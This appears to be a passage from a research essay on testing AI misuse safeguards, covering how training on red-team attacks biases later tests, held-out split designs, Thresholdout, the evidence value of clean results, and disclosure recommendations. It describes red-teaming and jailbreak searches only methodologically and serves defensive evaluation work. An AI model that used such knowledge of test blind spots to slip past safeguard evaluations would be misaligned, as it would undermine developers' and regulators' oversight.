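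How urgently a developer needs to fix a single weakness also depends on how much an attacker can do with it. In its analysis of biological and chemical misuse, OpenAI says it is less concerned about one response getting past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, leaving one weakness out of training for a few weeks would add little risk, but misjudging the total effort an attacker needs could add a lot. If a single answer were enough to cause severe harm, the developer would have to fix the weakness before giving anyone access, even if that made the test less valid.

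Training on everything and then hiring a new team gives the developer both full protection and a valid measurement. In the high-stakes example, the new team costs $150,000, plus about $8 million in delayed benefits if the 4% turns out to be right. Hiring the team is worth that cost if there is more than about a 7% chance that the rerun is as wrong as it is in this example.

This solution works only as long as the developer can find skilled people whose methods haven't already shaped its safeguards. Once it trains the safeguards on the new team's 200 attacks, it needs another team for the next measurement.

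## How can the test stay valid while safeguards keep improving?

A developer that updates its safeguards every few weeks can't hire a new red team for every update. Between major tests, it has to rely on the attacks it already has, so it must decide which to train on and which to keep for testing. How it divides them determines which kinds of overfitting the test can detect.

### Ways of dividing the attacks

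The simplest method is to shuffle all the red-team queries, train on half and test on the other half. Once the developer has removed near-copies, this shows whether the safeguards have merely learned the wording of the training queries. But it can't show whether they have overfitted to the red team's strategies, because almost every strategy ends up in both halves.

In the earlier invented example of 200 attacks, experts used each of 20 strategies ten times. The chance that all ten attacks for a given strategy fall in the test half is less than 0.1%, and the chance that every strategy appears in the training half is about 98%. A random split tests the safeguards on an unfamiliar strategy only when the red team used that strategy once or twice.

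To test for overfitting to strategies, the developer has to put all the queries for each strategy in either the training set or the test set. If the collection is small, it can rotate which strategies it holds out, so that every strategy is used for both training and testing. For example, it could divide the 20 strategies into five groups of four and train five versions of a classifier, leaving a different group out of each version's training and testing the version on that group. Together, the five results estimate how well this way of training handles an unfamiliar strategy. The developer can then train a final version on all the strategies, although it will have no unused attacks left to test that version. Training this many versions is practical for a small classifier but much less so for the assistant.

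Sorting the attacks takes judgement, so two people could do it independently, and the developer could merge any groups they disagree about.

Splitting by red teamer means training on some people's queries and testing on other people's, as Geva and colleagues recommended for language datasets. This controls for personal habits, but it controls for strategies only if the two groups use different ones, which is unlikely if they have shared tips.

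A developer can also split by date, for example by training on attacks from before June and testing on those from June. This resembles deployment, where patches are based on past attacks and have to work against future ones. But attackers in June were trying to beat the safeguards in place at the time. If the developer keeps only their successes, those safeguards will appear to fail every time, so it has to keep the failed attempts too.

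Another option is to train on each attack only after scoring it. The developer records the attack's result on the version the red teamer first attacked, then adds the query to the training data for the next version. Each attack contributes one score and can still be used for training. However, if the same people keep attacking, later scores will make the safeguards look stronger than they are, as with patching.

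Using a new team for each major version avoids this problem but has the drawback discussed earlier. The new team may still use many of the old team's strategies, which is realistic if outside attackers would use them too.

Finally, an outside organisation can keep a private set of attacks, run it against each version and give the developer only the score. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain held-out test collections under controlled access. Capability testing offers a precedent. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that tests models, though not their safeguards, on data their developers can't access. It will begin with models that process images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

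Attacks are harder to keep private than exam questions because the developer usually runs the system under test. The developer's logs record whatever the outside organisation sends, and routine monitoring may flag successful attacks for patching. The developer would have to agree to exclude this traffic from training, or provide a copy of the system that keeps no logs.

Outside testers also want developers to fix the weaknesses they find. The AI Security Institute says one benefit of its work is that developers can improve their safeguards after feedback on specific attacks. But once the institute has reported an attack, it can't treat that attack as private in the next round of testing.

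The table shows which kinds of overfitting each design can detect.

| Design | Exact wording | Attack strategy | Red teamers' habits | List of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Yes, without near-copies | No | No | No |
| Split by strategy | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Split by red teamer | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Split by date | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Training only after scoring | Yes | Partly | No | No |
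| Fresh team | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only with a new list |
| Private attacks held by a third party | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only with a new list |

None of these designs detects overfitting to the graders unless new graders also take part. A developer could combine several designs. For routine updates, it could train on attacks only after scoring them. It could also rotate strategies when it retrains a classifier and hire a new team for each major version.

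### Three success rates side by side

A developer can check how much its safeguards have overfitted by measuring three attack success rates on the same version of them. It reruns the red team's old queries, runs new wordings of those queries, and has new people attack the system. All three tests should use the same harmful requests and the same graders, so that differences in the success rates don't come from either.

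Someone who had no part in training should write the new wordings. If the developer used the same language model to paraphrase queries for both the training data and the test, the safeguards might recognise that model's style.

The developer also needs a baseline, so it should measure all three rates on a saved copy of the last version not trained on the queries. It can assign newcomers at random to the old or the new version without telling them which one they have.

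Suppose the results are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Attacks | Old version | New version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old queries | 70% | 2% | 68 points |
| New wordings of the old queries | 65% | 6% | 59 points |
| Attacks by new people | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The new people now succeed less often, so the safeguards have improved. The improvement extends beyond exact wording, since the new wordings fail almost as often as the old queries. But the success rate fell 39 points more for the new wordings than for the new people, which is overfitting to the red team by the measure used earlier.

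The training removed about 91% of the successes for new wordings but only 40% for new people. The new people's success rate had less room to fall because it started lower, but that doesn't explain the difference in the proportion removed.

Sorting the new people's attacks by strategy would help explain the gap. Suppose 60% of their attempts on the new version used strategies from the old queries and succeeded 8% of the time, while the other 40% used different strategies and succeeded 63% of the time. The 8% is close to the 6% for reworded queries, so who wrote the attacks made little difference. The safeguards mainly fail against unfamiliar strategies, and training on more paraphrases of the old queries would probably not help much. The developer should look for new strategies to train on, and use the overall success rate of 30% in its safety case.

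If old queries succeeded 2% of the time, new wordings of them 27%, and queries from new attackers 30%, the safeguards would mostly have learned the exact wording of the old queries, and training on more varied wordings might help. If all three rates were near 2%, the training would seem to have carried over to new attackers, as long as those attackers had done well against the old version of the safeguards.

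With 100 independent attempts, the margin of error on the 30% is about 9 points either way, so small differences may be due to chance. The margin is wider in practice because attempts by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. The developer also needs harmless prompts in the same style as the attacks, as in the tests of refusal training.

The developer should record how long the new people take to get each request fulfilled on both versions, because a safety case needs a number of hours and the diagnostic doesn't directly give one.

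### Reusing a held-out set

A developer may want to test dozens of classifier versions on the same held-out attacks, but the best version's score will then be partly luck. In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed limiting this effect by controlling what the analyst learns from each test.

Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. Applied to a classifier, it would work like this:

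1. The developer submits a version of the classifier, and the algorithm calculates its success rate on both the training attacks and the held-out attacks.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, which the algorithm varies slightly at random, it returns the training rate.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out rate with some random noise added, and deducts one use from a fixed budget.
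4. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new held-out data.

Suppose the threshold is 3 percentage points (the numbers here are invented). One version lets through 8% of the training attacks and 9% of the held-out ones, so the algorithm returns 8%, and the developer learns only that the version hasn't overfitted by much. Another version lets through 2% and 14%, and the algorithm might return 13.2%. This warns the developer about overfitting, but the noise prevents the developer from working out how the classifier did on any one attack.

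The threshold therefore reserves the budget for cases where the training score is misleading. The noise prevents a developer from gradually tuning its classifier to the quirks of particular held-out examples. The method draws on differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any individual in it.

This method would suit a task like setting the threshold of Anthropic's small classifier, for which Cunningham and colleagues used internal red-teaming data. The developer could compare several thresholds using noisy scores while someone else held the attacks. But the method would need a large collection of attacks. With only 200, each attack accounts for half a percentage point of the score, and enough noise to hide that contribution could also hide the differences between good versions. The studies of image classifiers and Kaggle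 contests suggest that ordinary reuse of a large test set does little harm, so the method is mostly a precaution.

Thresholdout limits only what the developer learns from scores, so it offers no protection if the developer trains on the held-out attacks.

The algorithm also doesn't help when attackers adapt. It guarantees accuracy only for the population the held-out examples came from, and only if they were drawn independently from it. If attackers abandon the strategies that the safeguards now block, next month's attacks come from a different population, so even a perfectly accurate success rate for last month could be a poor forecast.

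### How much does a clean result prove?

Even a valid test may be too small to support the claim a developer wants to make. Kaur calculates how strongly a result with no harmful answers should change someone's mind about a system. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that harmful answers occur at a worrying rate p or at an acceptable rate rp, where r is less than 1. If none of n independent prompts gets a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

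Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

The ratio Λ is the probability of a clean result at the worrying rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. After a clean result, the new odds of the worrying rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. A ratio of 1 means the test provides no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

Suppose the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, and the developer runs 520 prompts, the number in the widely used benchmark AdvBench. A clean result has about a 59% chance at the higher rate and a 77% chance at the lower one, so Λ is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 44%.

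The same test is much more informative about common failures. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on only 138 prompts has a 25% probability at the higher rate and a 50% probability at the lower one, so it halves the odds that the rate is 1%. Reducing those odds tenfold takes 457 prompts, and AdvBench has enough for that too.

The number of prompts needed to multiply the odds by a factor τ is roughly −ln τ / [p(1 − r)], so it rises tenfold when the worrying rate falls by a factor of ten. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and judges an unsafe release to be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need 914 clean prompts if the worrying rate is 1%, 9,203 if it is 0.1% and 92,096 if it is 0.01%.

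Showing that an update has improved the safeguards takes more data than this. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update halved a 1% harm rate. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

### Why training queries don't count

These calculations assume that each test prompt is an independent chance to observe the harm rate. A query from the training data doesn't meet this assumption, because the safeguard will probably block it whether the harm rate for other prompts is 1% or 0.5%. A clean result is then almost equally likely under both hypotheses, so Λ is close to 1.

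For example, suppose 124 of the 138 prompts were in the training data and the safeguard blocks them in either case, so only the other 14 provide evidence. Raising the ratio for one prompt to the power of 14 gives a Λ of 0.93, so the clean result lowers the odds by 7% instead of 50%. Rerunning more of the training queries wouldn't help.

Prompts that share a strategy are not independent either, even if none was in the training data. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard formula from survey sampling, which gives the effective number of prompts as

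n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they give about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Kaur calls this a rough approximation and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly. Under either method, a clean result is weaker evidence when the prompts are clustered.

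The calculations also assume that test prompts represent the ones the system will face. Kaur points out that a clean result on one population of prompts, taken alone, sets no limit on the harm rate in another. All the remaining failures could involve prompts that are rare in the test and common in deployment. Training on the test queries makes this more likely, because it removes the failures the test can find and may leave the others in place.

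Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur considers collecting real attack traffic a higher priority than building larger benchmarks. Developers who monitor their own systems are well placed to collect it.

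### Counting people as trials

A human red team may complete very few independent trials. Kaur argues that when an expert sends 100 queries, each shaped by the last reply, they count as one trial. A second independent trial requires someone else to start over without knowing what the first person learned.

If ten new red teamers each spend 40 hours on the system and all fail, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of similar attackers would succeed in that time. To lower this limit to 5%, the developer would need 59 new red teamers to all fail.

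One skilled person's failure can still be strong evidence that safeguards are adequate if that person would usually beat weak safeguards and rarely beat adequate ones. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time in the unsafe case and 10% in the safe one. It therefore fails 10% of the time in the unsafe case and 90% in the safe one, so a single failure reduces the odds of the unsafe case ninefold. If the question were whether the harm rate was 0.1% or 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts, none producing harm, to shift the odds as much.

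Training on a red teamer's queries makes that person's next failure weaker evidence that the safeguards are adequate. Suppose it lowers their chance of success to 20% against safeguards that are still weak against everyone else, and to 5% against adequate ones (again, invented numbers). They would then fail 80% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. A failure therefore reduces the odds that the safeguards are weak by only about 16%, though the second test may have cost the developer as much as the first.

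Kaur recommends measuring how often a procedure succeeds against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. The equivalent for safeguards would be measuring how often the red team beats a version with known weaknesses. The team should not have found those weaknesses earlier, or its success would show only that it remembers them.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's draft voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), recommend that developers avoid overlap between "data used to train a model and data used in capability evaluations" and measure any overlap that remains. The recommendations on red-teaming safeguards don't include an equivalent clause.

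This is backwards if the main concern is missing a danger, because leaked test items usually cause errors on the safe side in a capability test but not in a safeguard test.

Other recommendations in the draft reduce the problem indirectly. NIST asks developers to consider the red team's independence when choosing its members and to compare its expertise and resources with those of a real attacker. If the red team still falls short of the attacker, the developer should consider making its task easier. Arguably, a red team whose best methods no longer work falls short in this way. NIST also suggests that developers who add safeguards in response to identified risks consider another round of red teaming before release, though the draft doesn't specify new people for it. NIST further suggests leaving a margin of safety for what attackers may learn after release, and a larger one when the risk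 is more severe or less certain.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan and comes with a template of questions for developers. According to the institute's summary, the developer states what its safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

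The summary contains no advice on separating test attacks from training data. It lists static tests on existing datasets as one kind of evidence, but these are especially vulnerable to overlap because the developer may have trained on the same datasets. Regular reassessment would help only if each round used new attacks.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* advises separating the red team from the people who build the mitigations. This makes the testers less likely to share the builders' assumptions or want the safeguards to pass. But a separate red team could still send all its transcripts to the safeguard team for training, and the next test would have the same bias.

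Guidance on benchmark testing covers contamination in more detail, but most of it doesn't extend to red teaming. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes safeguard and red-team testing, including automated tests of refusals. In separate advice about cheating in evaluations, NIST notes that evaluators can publish a representative sample of tasks and still keep a held-out test set. Red-team organisers could do something similar by publishing a few old attacks for each broad category, but they would have to assume that developers know any strategy these attacks reveal.

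A developer could therefore follow much of this guidance and still train on its red team's queries. Clymer and colleagues' rule would prohibit that, but it isn't official guidance.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

A reader can't judge the bias in a safeguard test from the attack success rate alone. The developer also needs to disclose how earlier attacks influenced the safeguards:

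- **Use of attacks.** The report should state which red-team attacks the developer used for training, patching or setting thresholds, and when. It should also cover examples that staff wrote after reading the red team's transcripts.
- **People.** The report should give the number of red teamers who had attacked earlier versions, and separate their results from those of newcomers.
- **Old and new attacks.** The developer should report success rates for old queries, new wordings and new people separately, with the same figures for the previous version.
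- **Requests and graders.** Readers need to know whether the safeguard team had seen the list of harmful requests, and whether the graders had helped to produce training data.
- **Versions.** If the developer changed the safeguards after the test, the report should describe the changes and any new red teaming that followed.
- **Counts.** The report should give the numbers of successes, attempts, people and strategies, as well as the percentages.

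Some of this is close to existing guidance. NIST wants developers to document each red team's composition, expertise, access and available time, so they would only have to add whether its members' earlier queries were used in training. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends standard reporting of how easily attackers can bypass safeguards and how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. It also recommends that developers report how they reassess safeguards after new findings, and give separate results for each major way of accessing the model, since safeguards may differ between them.

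Counts can be ambiguous unless the developer explains what it counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of bad responses. Readers can estimate the share of prompts on which the model sometimes fails, but not the share of responses that are harmful. In a review of nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none with the information needed to adjust for related prompts.

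Developers have good reason to withhold some details, because a list of successful strategies would help attackers. They can publish the number of strategies and the results for each group of red teamers without describing the methods, and show the full records to an outside reviewer. The AI Security Institute likewise suggests sharing the full justification with third parties and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

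The conclusion a reader should draw from a red-team result can depend on how many of the hours came from people whose earlier queries had entered training. Suppose a developer reports that its red team spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the chance of finding one is the same in every hour, this implies with 95% confidence that the average search takes at least 334 hours. But if 800 of those hours came from people whose earlier queries had entered training, only 200 came from newcomers, and the newcomers' results alone imply, with the same confidence, an average of at least 67 hours.
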